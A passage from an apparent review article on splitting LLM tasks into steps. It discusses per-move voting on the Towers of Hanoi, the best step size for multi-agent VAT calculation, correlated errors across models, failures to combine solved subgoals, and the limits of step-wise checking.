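At 99%, the finest split is the cheapest. At 99.9%, calls of 100 moves are slightly cheaper, because there are fewer votes to win and each needs a lead of only two instead of three. That advantage may not be real, because the formulas assume that p stays the same as calls get longer and that all wrong votes go to one alternative. Meyerson and colleagues point out that the second assumption favours large calls. But the formulas also leave out the cost of repeating the instructions in every call, and including it would favour calls of more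 than one move.

In the full run, with a lead of three, the system made every move correctly. State-of-the-art models working alone in 2025 reliably solved the puzzle only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves. The researchers showed that the finest split can work, but they didn't measure how accuracy changes with step size, because they ran the whole puzzle only at one move per call.

### What the voting needs

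Three features of the puzzle made this possible. First, the right way to divide it was known and included in every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model also had to decide how to divide the problem, with votes on both the divisions and the answers. It scored 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers.

Second, each call needs only a short state, made up of the disk positions and the last move. Some ordinary reasoning comes close to this. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), two Qwen3 models kept over 75% of their accuracy on mathematics and science questions when they could look back at less than 15% of their reasoning.

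Third, the errors were mostly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But the full run contained more repeated errors than expected by chance, and one move needed 18 votes. The system reduced these errors by discarding any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since such responses often came from confused reasoning.

If the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more votes makes that answer more likely to win. If this happened on one move in 100,000, about ten of the million moves would fail whatever the value of k. This may also be why voting helped so little in Sinha and colleagues' task, where the model often couldn't do two additions in a turn without written reasoning, and every vote started from the same flawed history. Using different models doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In *Design and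 Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the errors of three models had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have raised accuracy from about 82% to 91%, but the actual gain was smaller.

### Changing the step size on one task

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided the same task among one, two, three or five workers (separate calls to the model with their own instructions), keeping the model, tools and checks the same. The task was to work out the sales tax on 40 invented cross-border invoices, which takes five decisions: the type of product, the country whose rules apply, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer or the seller owes the tax. Each configuration ran 200 times. The last three columns count the wrong results by the decision where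 the first error occurred.

| Workers | Accuracy | Country | Rate | Who owes the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | 83.0% | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | 83.0% | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 77.0% | 6 | 1 | 39 |

The first split nearly eliminated errors about the country. The finest split made the last decision worse, since a worker with no other job had to reconcile the other workers' results. This is a plausible explanation for why a middle size might be best, but the evidence is weak because none of the four main comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

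More computation might also explain the gain. When a simulated timeout forced the single worker to start again, it used about three times as many tokens and its accuracy rose to 88.0%, higher than any split in the table. Santos also gave a single agent outside this system a longer prompt to match the tokens used by two workers. That agent reached 76.5%, so a larger token budget alone did not reliably help.

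Replacing one worker's record with a false but correctly formatted one also did the most damage to the most finely split configurations. *OrchestraBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in chains of Claude calls. Its measure of the spread of hidden errors in meaning rose from 0.93 to 4.67 as the chains grew from three to seven stages. Tool failures, which are easy to notice, did not spread.

The best step size varied across other experiments. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3 32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either very small or very large ones. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, a small model learned to write out its current state at different intervals. Writing it out often raised accuracy but made the model less robust to disturbances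 in its reasoning. A moderate frequency balanced accuracy and robustness.

A simulation in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) suggests why the best size varies. Agents had to cover a fixed distance in 1 to 20 stages. With too few stages, an agent could run out of attempts before reaching the next stage, and with too many, small errors at each stage added up. The best number of stages depended on how far an agent could move at once.

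Sub-questions can also be parallel rather than sequential. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) tested a model that grades generated content by answering a list of sub-questions. Its average error was 0.083 with up to 10 sub-questions, 0.039 with 11 to 20, and 0.072 with 21 to 30. The longest lists could include redundant questions and requirements that weren't in the original request.

### Tasks that don't divide cleanly

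A model may solve every part of a problem and still fail to solve the whole. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a strong model break 354 mathematics problems into intermediate goals, leaving out the final step that combines them. They then tested six models on each goal alone, and on the whole problem with the goals and their answers provided. Each model solved every goal at least once in eight attempts, but never the whole problem, on 33% to 48% of the problems. Excluding likely grading errors lowers this to 24% to 37%.

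These shares would be smaller on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose problems where an earlier model had solved the goals but failed the whole problem. But the failures show that combining the solved goals can be the hard part. Making the lists of goals four times finer left the outcome unchanged for 85% of problems, about as many as when a different model wrote the lists. Still, on competition problems that one model had failed, it solved 45% when given the right list of goals and 13% when given a list from another problem.

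Research is also hard to divide because nobody knows beforehand which findings will matter. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates that adding a layer of agents between the sources and the lead agent keeps only 54% of the findings that a single agent would keep. The estimate combines two measurements. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57% of the time, and about one in sixteen instructions between agents went wrong. The true loss is probably smaller, since an agent may rightly ignore an irrelevant result. The benefit of the extra layer is that fewer items, and so fewer errors, reach the lead agent's context, which lasts for the whole task.

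### When finer steps gain accuracy

Checking each step and retrying the rejected ones can keep errors from accumulating, but only if the check is good enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove that a chain of N steps is correct throughout with a probability of at least

[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

where ρ is the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, R is the number of attempts allowed, and α is the largest share of accepted results that are wrong. With 100 steps, 12 attempts, a rejection rate of one half and 0.02% wrong acceptances, the guarantee is 95.6%, and the whole chain needs fewer than 200 attempts on average.

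More attempts make ρᴿ smaller but do not change α, the share of accepted results that are wrong. If α is 1%, even unlimited retries can guarantee only a 37% chance of getting all 100 steps right. Guaranteeing 95% requires α below about 0.05% for 100 steps and 0.005% for 1,000, unless later steps can repair earlier mistakes. Splitting a task into ten times as many steps therefore helps only if wrong results become about ten times rarer at each step.

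A single move in the Towers of Hanoi meets this requirement because it is easy enough for repeated votes to make errors extremely rare, and the next call needs only the disk positions and the last move. Finer steps lose accuracy when a sub-question loses context it depends on, when a plausible error passes the check, or when most of the difficulty lies in combining the results. In that last case, dividing the earlier work further doesn't make the hardest step easier, and it adds more steps where errors can occur.
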